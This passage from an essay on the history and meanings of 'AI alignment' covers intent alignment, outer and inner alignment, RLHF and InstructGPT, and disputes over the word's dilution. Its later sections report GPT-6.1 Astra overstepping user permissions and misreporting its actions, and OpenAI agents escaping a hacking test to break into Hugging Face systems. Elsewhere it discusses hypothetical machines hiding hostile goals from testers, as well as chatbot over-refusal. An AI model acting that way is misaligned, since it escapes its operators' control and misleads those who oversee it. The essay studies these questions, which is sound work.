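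Christiano's own use of "wants" falls somewhere between the columns. He told Dai that he meant an idealized kind of wanting that was hard to define, and that calling a person's values "true" only added emphasis. Dai said this explained much of their disagreement, because most people take "wants" to mean what somebody wants now. Christiano's home page also allows for an idealized sense, defining alignment as building machines that faithfully try to do what we want, "or what we ought to want them to do".

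A participant in the discussion also partly answered Christiano's complaint that a definition based on outcomes would include work on making AI more capable. The participant suggested that research is mainly capability research if it makes possible outcomes that take more intelligence to bring about, and mainly alignment research if it leads to more desirable outcomes at a given level of difficulty. Many projects do both, but this distinction still separates the two effects.

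### Shared values and fair wages

Christiano's definition leaves open why the AI is trying to do what H wants. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished an AI that serves H because it shares H's values from one that serves H because it gets something in return. His example of the second was a machine that cares only about paperclips and takes a job, does the work well, and spends its wages on paperclips, leaving both it and its employer better off.

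If this arrangement is good enough, alignment may be much easier than people fear. If extreme optimization turns a small difference in values into a disaster, a machine's values have to match a person's very precisely, whereas trade only needs both sides to gain. The usual objection is that a superintelligence would have no more reason to trade with people than people have to trade with ants. The writer replied that AIs would also depend on stable laws and that attempts to seize power are risky. He added that better AIs would make them obsolete too, which gives them a reason not to start robbing the weak.

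Christiano was less confident about a society of AI employees whose aims differed from those of humans. In the interview with Filan, he imagined 10 billion humans living alongside 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability. If most of those systems had different aims, people might not be able to take back the work they had delegated, because the systems would control the means of doing so. The hired paperclip machine behaves well only while the arrangement serves its goal, and it may stop once it no longer needs its employer.

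His 2018 text does not make clear whether this machine is aligned. The machine meets the text's definition because it is trying to do what its operator wants. But the text also describes alignment as preventing an AI and its operator from having different preferences, and this machine's preferences plainly differ from its operator's.

### Outer and inner alignment

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues introduced another distinction, between outer and inner alignment. Developers train modern AI by choosing an objective, such as a score, and repeatedly adjusting a system so that it scores better. Outer alignment means that the objective rewards the right thing. Inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations it did not meet in training.

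Taylor and colleagues had already retold a parable that illustrates the second problem. The US army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does remarkably well. But all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to tell the photographs apart by their brightness. The objective of labeling the tanks correctly was sound, but classifying by brightness satisfied it just as well in training. They used the story to argue that a machine should notice such ambiguities and ask about them.

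A tank classifier isn't trying to do anything in the ordinary sense, but the same kind of error in a more capable system could produce a goal its makers never chose. Christiano made this point by comparing training with natural selection. Outer and inner alignment are therefore both parts of the problem of motive. If a developer gets both right, the system should try to do what the developer wants.

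Hubinger later defined an objective as outer-aligned if every system that performs optimally on it, after perfect training on unlimited data, is intent-aligned. He called a system intent-aligned if the goal revealed by its behaviour is "aligned with humans". A commenter gave the example of a robot that only wants to beat him at chess. While the robot is weak, it just makes good moves, but a stronger one might work out that it could drug his tea. He asked whether an aligned goal has to be harmless only at the robot's present level of ability or however powerful the robot becomes.

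By Christiano's definition, the chess robot is not aligned even while it is weak, because it is trying to win rather than to do what its opponent or owner wants. Within a few years, "intent alignment" had thus acquired a second meaning, which depends on whether the machine's goal is safe to pursue rather than on whether the machine is trying to help its operator.

### The three test cases

The confined machine is not intent-aligned, because its goals are hostile. Christiano gave the secure box as an example of something his definition excludes. Under the compromise of April 2018, however, designing the box would count as alignment work, because the box is meant to contain a machine that is trying to do the wrong thing.

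The polite chatbot is harder to judge. Christiano thought that alignment becomes difficult to discuss when a system has very little ability, for instance if it can't recognize or communicate with its operator. A chatbot can communicate, but its answers don't establish what it is trying to do, or whether "trying" is the right word for it. A few years ago, Shah thought that probably all existing systems based on deep learning were too weak for anyone to speak coherently of their motivation. That judgement is much less convincing for later systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

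If an operator wants to rule the world and an obedient machine is trying to bring that about, the machine is intent-aligned almost by definition. Christiano's definition concerns how to get an AI to try to do the right thing by its operator, and leaves the question of which thing is right to others. If the machine succeeds and nobody else ever again has a say in the future, an aligned AI will have caused an existential catastrophe.

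One way to avoid this conclusion is to use the idealized sense of "wants". Perhaps the operator would give up his ambition if he thought about it more clearly, as Yudkowsky's Fred would give up his plan to murder Steve. A machine aligned in this sense would then refuse to help. But it would be overruling its operator's explicit orders based on its own theory of what he really wants, which could be wrong. And the idealized sense doesn't help if the operator would still want to rule the world after any amount of reflection.

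Intent alignment does not guarantee safety. A forum participant who defined "AGI safety" in a similarly narrow way compared it with nuclear weapons safety, which covers accidents and unauthorized launches but not a launch that a government orders, even though nobody would call the result safe. He considered deliberate misuse of AI a serious problem and wanted to discuss it separately.

Intent-aligned AI could lead to disaster even if its operator is not a tyrant. In 2023 another participant argued that even perfect intent alignment might not lead to a safe outcome. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he said, "the world might end by noon". An AI that perfectly serves its operator increases what that person can do, and millions of people with such machines could still fight each other or start an arms race. He also thought that a moderate improvement in alignment might mainly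 increase demand for AI, because people will use a machine more if it does what they want.

Shah's argument that good motives make extinction much less likely still partly holds. It covers a machine's own mistakes, because a machine that is trying to help will usually stop when somebody tells it that it is doing harm. It doesn't cover an obedient machine that is doing harm because someone wants it to, since that machine is not making a mistake and would stop only if that person told it to.

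Christiano told Filan that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value. He also counted wars fought with AI and bad collective decisions as risks, and said people would have to deal with some of these before AI systems were competent enough to help.

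## Alignment as the training and testing of language models

In the four years after Christiano published his definition, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic turned alignment into something they could measure, roughly by having people read two answers from a chatbot and say which was better. This is easier than observing whether a machine is trying to do what its operator wants. By 2022, "aligning" a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, was a step in making a product.

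### From motives to behaviour

In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues defined the "agent alignment problem" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as the problem of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". By this standard, Christiano's assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is not aligned, even if he is trying to help, because his behaviour does not match what the employer intended.

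Leike and his co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, faced a practical problem in reinforcement learning, which needs a reward to maximize. An Atari game supplies a score, but answering emails and running a business do not. Researchers often used substitutes, such as an automatic score for translations, but got poor results when they trained a system directly on them.

They proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback and then training the agent to earn it. This assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. It also assumes that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it, as a diner can judge a soup without being able to cook it.

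Leike and colleagues still wanted a method that would work for agents with superhuman abilities, and thought anything less could only be a stopgap. They suggested that agents trained in this way could help people evaluate the next agent on tasks too complex for people to judge on their own. They left out the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and when it should disobey, and considered only one agent with one user.

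### Helpful, honest and harmless

Three years later, researchers at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, proposed a definition for chatbots. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless:

- A helpful AI makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it needs, and redirects an ill-informed request. Someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, for example, should hear about easier ways to do it.
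- An honest AI gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It is also honest about its own abilities.
- A harmless AI is not offensive or discriminatory, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

Unlike the 2018 definition, "harmless" covers people other than the user. It can conflict with "helpful", since the most helpful answer to someone who wants a bomb is harmful. Askell and her co-authors accepted that the best behaviour would be a compromise and that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures. They wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

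Askell and colleagues also knew they were applying the word to much weaker systems than many alignment researchers had in mind. Some of the people most worried about alignment thought extremely capable AIs would pose a qualitatively different problem. Askell and colleagues shared this concern, but argued that it was best to start by trying to align a system at the current level of ability. If they succeeded, they could study how well their methods worked as models grew. Repeated failure would be a reason for more alignment research and more caution about building larger models.

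The chatbot was therefore a way to study the older problem, as the word "laboratory" in the title indicates. But the definition does not mention that problem, so a company could adopt the three criteria without sharing the reason for them.

### How preference training works

The best-known method for making a model meet such criteria is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's alignment team used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, the company's existing language model. Jan Leike was by then one of the team's leaders, and Christiano co-wrote the paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

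The stated purpose was to align language models with "user intent", which included explicit instructions and implicit wishes, such as not being misled. GPT-3 often failed to follow either, because its makers had trained it to predict text from the internet. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, which might plausibly come next on a web page but were not what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues called the prediction objective "misaligned".

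They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and trained the model in three steps:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings, for about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
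3. The first model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the first model to earn higher scores. Nobody had to judge these answers by hand.

The second step turns people's comparisons into numbers. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

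Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being the one the labeler prefers. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the error is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the error is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, so training changes the scores more. A ranking of four answers supplies six comparisons, and a ranking of nine supplies 36.

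The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own answers averaged zero.

In the third step, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. This is the problem Russell described, in which a machine optimizes an imperfect objective too well. To limit it, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

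β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the starting model gives them equally often. The model would do best by always giving the first answer if there were no penalty, but with β = 0.5 it does best by giving that answer about 88% of the time, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward.

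The labelers see answers, the reward model predicts their choices, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. None of these steps checks what the model is trying to do, so the result might be a system that wants to help people, one that wants high ratings, or one to which the word "wants" doesn't apply.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

In the main comparison, labelers compared different models' answers to the same customer prompts. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The models had the same basic design, so a small amount of human feedback had raised the labelers' ratings more than making the model over 100 times larger.

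| Comparison between the largest models | Result |
|---|---|
| Labelers choose between InstructGPT and GPT-3 | InstructGPT preferred 85% of the time |
| The same, when GPT-3 first receives examples of following instructions | InstructGPT preferred 71% of the time |

The smaller gap in the second row suggests that part of the improvement came from making clear to GPT-3 what kind of text to produce. The paper also reports that in tasks such as summarizing a document, where the answer should add nothing new, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. They showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

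Most of the prompts came from customers who had been using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which gave it an advantage. But InstructGPT also did much better than GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the result did not simply reflect the tastes of the labelers who supplied it.

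The result is good evidence that the method gives people more of what they ask for. It is weaker evidence of alignment with "human values", and the researchers claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, followed instructions written by OpenAI, and agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Customers also influenced the result, because their prompts determined what the model was trained on.

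InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely be destroyed. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers thought this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise.

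InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, which its makers called perhaps its greatest limitation. During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first, although in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It was still a leading example of alignment in early 2022, though many people would soon take "aligned" to mean that a model refuses harmful requests.

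In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers described "helpful, honest, and harmless" as a pragmatic definition of alignment and worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface". For example, the gender biases of their trained models closely followed those of the models they had started from.

### The alignment tax

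If training a model to behave well makes it worse at other things, the loss is called an alignment tax. The first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The researchers reduced the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the third step of training. This removed most of the loss, and labelers liked the answers no less, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some tests.

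The tax matters because a company may choose a more capable model over an aligned one if it can't have both. Leike and his co-authors had made the same point in 2018, before they had a language model to measure, when they asked that aligned agents not cost more or perform worse than others. Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses the term more broadly, to mean whatever people give up by insisting on an aligned AI, which could include time and money as well as test scores.

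InstructGPT's drawbacks were small by this wider measure. The third training step for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Anthropic's early results were also encouraging. Askell and her co-authors placed 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before the user's question. This made small models worse at tasks such as programming, perhaps because the added text interfered with the task, but large models did about as well as before.

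These figures show what it took to make a model's answers more acceptable, but not what it would take to make a superintelligence safe. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that working on existing models did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They thought the practical feedback was worth this limitation, and pointed out that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems included RLHF.

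### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people could soon see what a company's alignment training did to a model. The chatbot was useful and fluent, but it also declined requests, added warnings and avoided some political opinions. People who disliked this behaviour could use the technical term "alignment" for its cause.

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (dated 13 December 2022 by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site), Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people frustrated by those systems might turn against alignment as a whole. He thought it would be very bad if confusing alignment with company policy undermined efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

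Christiano distinguishes the method of controlling a system from the uses developers make of it. If researchers solve the technical problem, each developer can decide whether its system writes sexual content or comments on current politics. Customers can choose between developers, and legislators can set limits. A person can therefore dislike all of ChatGPT's refusals and still want its makers to be able to control what it does. The only decision Christiano wanted to influence was whether developers release systems with a significant risk of causing human extinction.

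One reader made the complaint that Christiano had predicted, writing that alignment seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" so subtly and quickly that nobody noticed. Someone replied that this was inaccurate even for ChatGPT, because honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work. The comments are undated, but other readers in the discussion were already asking about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

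Other examples from those months show how preference training came to look like censorship. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since cut ties with the company, complained in 2022 about "training AI to be woke". In March 2023, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* described InstructGPT's reward model as a "censor". The label is misleading, though it may have been meant as harmless shorthand. The reward model raised the scores of clear, correct answers as well as lowering the scores of offensive ones, and InstructGPT still followed most harmful instructions.

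By then there was also demand for models without such restrictions. A reader of Christiano's post described the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator whose maker had removed sexual content from its training pictures. The reader knew of someone who had bought a machine with four expensive processors to train a different version, and expected "censored" models to lead more people to do the same. The restriction in this example came from filtering data, not from preference training. But the difference hardly mattered to a user who couldn't get the picture they wanted, so it was easy to treat "uncensored" and "unaligned" as the same thing.

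That step confuses two questions. If a developer sets out to train a chatbot that never refuses, and succeeds, the chatbot does what the developer wants and could be perfectly aligned by Christiano's definition.

The popular meaning did, however, have some basis in researchers' own definitions. Being inoffensive is part of "harmless", one of Anthropic's three criteria, and the critics treated that part as the whole. Christiano's wording had also changed, from an AI trying to do what its operator wanted in 2018 to one trying to do what its "designer" wanted in the 2022 post. When a chatbot refuses a request, the operator might be the user who made the request, while the designer is the company that chose the refusal. He also called existing systems "misaligned" on the basis of their behaviour rather than their motives, because they often did things their designers did not want, such as making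 up facts.

Another reader argued more persuasively that if only a few companies can afford to build competitive AI, customers may not find one that suits them, and better control over AI will give those companies great cultural power. People could then reasonably object to alignment research itself, not only to company policies. Christiano answered that anyone who fears how AI will empower their opponents should oppose its development rather than hope that nobody can control it. He is right that uncontrollable AI would be a poor defence against powerful companies, but his argument that customers can choose still depends on their having real alternatives.

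One suggestion in the discussion, which would have taken little effort, was for OpenAI to state in ChatGPT's interface that it had aligned the model to raters it had chosen, so that annoyed users would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model.

### Official and company definitions by 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report published in July 2026, says that "alignment" has many definitions, not all of them compatible. A common one requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to be consistent with what its creators or operators intended. But scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Researchers have therefore concentrated on behaviour, and much of their work uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

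This comes close to the 2018 definition, except that it doesn't specify whose intentions count. It also makes alignment hard to distinguish from ordinary quality. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls one current meaning "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", in which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want. The paper treats this as a kind of task reliability and points out that aligning a system then amounts to making it better at its tasks. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's definition lets in capability research, and the same objection applies here.

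*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that many researchers adopt Anthropic's three criteria, "helpful, honest, harmless", as a ready-made set of values and rarely ask whether their data and tests embody them. Developers have also begun to publish long documents, called specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave. These make "as intended" more definite, because outsiders can compare a model's answers with the developer's written intentions.

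Companies still use "misaligned" for different things. *Unmitigated* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes two of them. Google's safety framework of May 2024 associated "misaligned AI" with systems "acting adversarially against humans". IBM's guidance on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) lists "misaligned actions" that include choosing tools in a biased way and using an agent beyond its intended purpose. The latter sounds more like misuse by a person than a problem with the system's aims.

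The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, likewise groups severe and everyday failures together. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report's category of risks from malfunctions includes loss of control, in which an AI operates beyond anyone's control, as well as false information, flawed computer code and misleading medical advice. Wiener's earlier examples also mixed severe and everyday failures.

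### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests the model also did not accurately disclose what it had done, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor.

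Scope means the limits of what a user has permitted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

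This is a new kind of alignment tax. InstructGPT's was a loss of a few points on public tests. Here, a model that always stops to ask is less useful, but one that never asks may do something its user would have forbidden. OpenAI gave up a planned release, at least for now. It intends to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

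All three articles draw on an interview with the Wall Street Journal. None reports how often the model deceived users or exceeded its permissions, so an outsider cannot tell from them how far it fell short of the standard.

Even so, the reasons for shelving the model are very different from the complaints about ChatGPT in 2022. Nobody reported that it was offensive or had the wrong politics as a reason for OpenAI's decision. The faults were closer to those MIRI had expected in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein warned that a capable machine might deceive its operators. MIRI's strawberry task, which ends with the machine doing nothing else, also tests whether a machine stays within its job.

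This use of "alignment" partly returns to the term's earlier concern with catastrophic risk. A system that misreports its actions and ignores its permissions would be much harder to stop if it were also much more capable. The danger to outsiders is already real. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

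But GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to respect a user's permissions and report honestly, which a company would also want from an ordinary office assistant. The model may have learned to overstep simply because its training rewarded finished work. The Singapore report treats experiments on abilities such as resisting shutdown as early evidence about components of a loss of control, not as evidence that current systems could cause a complete loss of control. Alignment tests now cover some of the ways a catastrophe might begin, but "aligned" has not come to mean "unlikely to cause a catastrophe".

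### The three test cases

The polite chatbot is the standard example of alignment in this sense, though it was a marginal case for MIRI and a difficult one for Christiano. Its refusal to explain how to make a bomb is almost exactly the example of harmlessness that Askell and colleagues gave. Under the 2018 definition, which considers a single user's intentions, the same refusal is a failure if that user wants the bomb. In the popular sense that appeared after ChatGPT, the refusal makes the chatbot aligned, whether the chatbot is well made or just overcautious.

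The confined machine, with its hostile goals, could pass any test based only on its answers. Labelers would rate its useful work highly, and it "behaves as intended" while it stays confined. Anthropic's criterion of honesty could exclude it, because an honest AI should ideally be truthful about its own internal state, and this machine would have to admit its hostility. But people can't check whether its account of itself is true by reading more of its answers. The example is an extreme version of the worry that preference training aligns models only on the surface.

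The obedient machine, which helps its operator take over the world, meets the 2018 definition because it behaves in accordance with its user's intentions, but it is not harmless, so it fails Anthropic's definition. It would do well on both points that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, since it never goes beyond what its operator has authorized and reports accurately what it has done.

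## Whether the word was diluted, and the names proposed instead

The complaint that people have watered down the word "alignment" amounts to an argument with four steps:

1. The term had one original sense, which was stopping AI from killing everyone.
2. Later users, especially at AI companies, changed it.
3. The change does harm, because people now count progress on how chatbots behave as progress against catastrophe.
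4. People should therefore restore the old sense or give it a new name.

Someone can reject this history and still think the term's current mix of meanings is dangerous. David Krueger, an AI researcher who says he works on "AI existential safety", wrote in 2023 that he did not think the history was that important and that he wanted good terms from then on.

### Whether there was one original sense

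Christiano rejected this claim in reply to a forum user who had written that the goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone. He reviewed the definitions given by Russell, MIRI, Yudkowsky and himself, and concluded that "there was no time" when the word meant that. The early definitions support him, since they all define alignment as something other than mere survival.

He also thought the confusion came from within a community that was "bad at defining and using terms", not from outsiders corrupting a clear term. In his view, the community had switched between definitions and smuggled disputed factual claims into them. For example, if alignment means whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, anyone who calls one project alignment work and another not has already assumed which will help.

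The forum user conceded that the term had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that discussions of alignment on LessWrong had usually been about it. That is plausible, but a word can have a broader meaning than the topic people usually use it to discuss. At a nuclear power station, for example, engineers' discussions of safety are often about radiation, even though the word "safety" also covers other hazards.

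The user also argued that Bostrom plainly had existential risk in mind, not gender bias, when he defined the control problem in terms of harm to the builders' interests. Christiano replied that if the control problem concerns only superintelligence, either nobody is researching it today or people have to argue about which current work will apply to superintelligence.

### Who changed it

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger links the change to GPT-3. GPT-3 could complete "Apple ->" with "Pomme" if a user first typed "Strawberry -> Fraise" and "Orange -> Orange". But it did not follow instructions, so people had to find clever ways to present tasks. Researchers who had doubted that alignment was a real problem now had a model that could do tasks but did not do them when asked. According to Krueger, they began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, whereas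 it had previously meant getting them to *want* to do it.

Leike and his co-authors used a definition of alignment based on behaviour in 2018, two years before GPT-3 appeared and made the problem practical.

The forum user who argued with Christiano thought that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions better was capability research. Christiano said that teaching a model to understand instructions makes it more capable, but if it already understands them, training it to follow them is alignment. The fruit example suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the abilities that later training made easy to use, so OpenAI's name for that training was more reasonable than the complaint implies.

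People who worried about catastrophe also gave the word different senses from the start. Bensinger recalled that "Friendly AI" had made the subject sound like it was only about giving machines good values, so MIRI wanted "a more generic and low-content word". Such a word was easy for others to interpret in their own way, and Russell and later Christiano had different ideas of what it should cover. MIRI failed to coordinate with them.

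Something similar had already happened to "AI safety". In *Alignment and safety, part one*, Krueger writes that people adopted that term around 2015 to make work on existential risk more respectable, by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. "AGI safety" was in use by 2012, so his date fits the broader meaning better than the first use of the phrase. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* opened with a question contrasting existential risks with the general ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to mean, and "alignment" was supposed to keep the two apart.

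Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and referred more specifically to existential risk. About five years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite in 2021.

### Two papers on the word's ambiguity

A more radical criticism is that "alignment" never had a definite meaning to dilute. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word without a fixed referent that different groups fill with their own meanings. Groups can unite behind such a word because nobody has to specify the goal. For example, almost anyone can support AI "aligned with human values" when the phrase doesn't specify which humans.

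Kirk and her co-authors support the comparison with a conceptual argument and a survey of how researchers collect data. A model cannot learn from an abstraction, so someone has to decide what human raters will judge and how much guidance they get. These two decisions give four kinds of data:

| | Raters follow a detailed definition | Raters use their own understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **A broad quality** | Choose the better summary, using a guide to what makes a summary good | Choose whichever answer you prefer |
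| **A named quality** | Choose the safer answer, using a company's written rules | Choose the more helpful answer, whatever "helpful" means to you |

If raters disagree while using a company's rules, somebody has probably misread the rules or made a mistake, but if they are using their own judgement, the disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure. Both kinds of data can go into training that developers call alignment.

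This is good evidence that the word covers different practices, but it doesn't show how common each practice is or whether the meaning changed over time. Kirk and colleagues sorted existing datasets into the four groups themselves, and admit that others might draw the boundaries differently. But the extinction sense had become marginal by 2023 for at least these researchers, whose list of rival definitions starts with standards, wants, motives, preferences and goals, and ends with "far-future notions of 'x-risk'".

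Calling the word "empty" still seems too strong, and it is more accurate to say it has too many meanings. Most of the definitions rule something out, and almost all of those about a machine's goals rule out a machine that has hostile goals but is confined.

A polysemous word has several related meanings, which is usually harmless. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls the ambiguity strategic when a speaker benefits from different audiences understanding the word differently. In public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in technical work it often means that a model did well at learning a reward or satisfying a constraint. A developer can benefit from the public impression and fall back on the technical meaning when challenged.

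They call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The incentives of companies, journalists and investors can produce it even if nobody intends to deceive. They also point out that engineers would once have called a system's unintended behaviour a bug. Calling it "misalignment" makes a defect sound like a philosophical disagreement between people and machines.

LaCroix and his co-authors base these conclusions on an analysis of example terms, which also include "hallucination", "agent" and "introspection". They show how the ambiguity could help a developer, but they don't measure how often it does or what policymakers take "aligned" to mean. Because their account doesn't depend on intent, the best test of it would be evidence about what audiences believe.

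"Alignment" also differs from "hallucination", which had an everyday meaning before researchers gave it a technical one. Researchers themselves gave "alignment" some of its broadest meanings. Russell, for example, wrote of the values of the human race. A developer who falls back on a narrow definition and a critic who insists on a broad one can therefore both cite specialists.

Neither paper counts how often researchers use each sense. Shen and colleagues reported a rise in alignment papers, but that count doesn't record what each paper meant by the word. A forum post called *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* reports Twitter polls in which people split fairly evenly between taking alignment to mean making AI good and taking it to mean making AI do what its makers intend. The polls were informal and open to whoever happened to see them, so they show that both meanings were in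 use but not which one researchers prefer. A sound study would sample papers from each year and record how each one uses the word. Without such a study, claims about what "most researchers" mean by it, including Krueger's, are impressions.

### Whether the mixture does harm

Krueger argues that when a developer calls a model "very aligned", listeners may assume that someone has established this. He calls establishing alignment "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself, because developers train a model by trial and error and can't directly inspect its goals. In practice, he writes, the claim means only that the model appears to its developers to be aligned.

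Treating alignment as all or nothing also causes confusion. No model behaves perfectly, so it is more useful to ask how aligned a model needs to be. Nobody knows, and the answer depends on the model's job. A translation app with slightly wrong values may do little damage because it acts only on command. If people hand control to an agent with the same flaw, they may not be able to take it back.

Finally, today's methods may fail on much smarter systems. Such systems might trick their testers, or other AIs might build them in ways that make current methods useless. Krueger observes that these confusions all make the situation look better than it is. His examples convincingly show how people could be misled. He also asserts that false assurance occurs, but he doesn't document a case.

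The meanings are easily confused. TIME's 2023 profile of Yudkowsky described alignment as a field that tries to avert "Terminator-like scenarios" by getting AI to do what its makers want. This treats obedience as the way to avoid catastrophe, but an obedient AI would cause one if its maker wanted to rule the world.

The main objection is that better chatbot behaviour may be real progress toward preventing catastrophe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch of Berkeley, argues that solutions to present-day safety problems could help with future systems if they still work on more powerful ones, but could create a false sense of security if they don't. Whether a method will carry over depends on the method itself, so renaming it won't settle the question.

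A forum user gave a simple version of the optimistic argument, saying that if engineers can't stop a chatbot from swearing when someone tries to make it swear, they probably can't stop a stronger one from blowing up the planet when someone's instructions imply that it should. This is a good reason to take small failures seriously, but success at preventing swearing doesn't show that engineers can control a system that understands its tests and has a reason to cheat on them.

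The mixture can also make people dismiss serious risks. Krueger argues that the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited confusion between "AI safety" and "wokeness" to brush aside worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because early work on language models focused on racial and gender bias. Some people responded by changing the name again, to "AI security".

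### Restoring the old sense

People would have to agree on what the original sense was before they could restore it. Dai wanted to keep a broad meaning that included working out what people really value. In 2023, Krueger instead recommended reserving "alignment" for getting an AI to *try* to do what people want. Christiano told the forum user that people could use the word however they liked, but that this was "a lame thing to get angry at labs about".

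A participant in the discussion of Krueger's 2023 note argued that any replacement term for catastrophic risk can enter ordinary use only if many people start talking about the subject, and that they will probably dilute the term for a while. Another participant expected that even "catastrophic risk" would come to cover events that kill dozens of people rather than millions. The history of "AI safety" supports this worry. A replacement might stay precise mainly because few people use it.

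### AI existential safety

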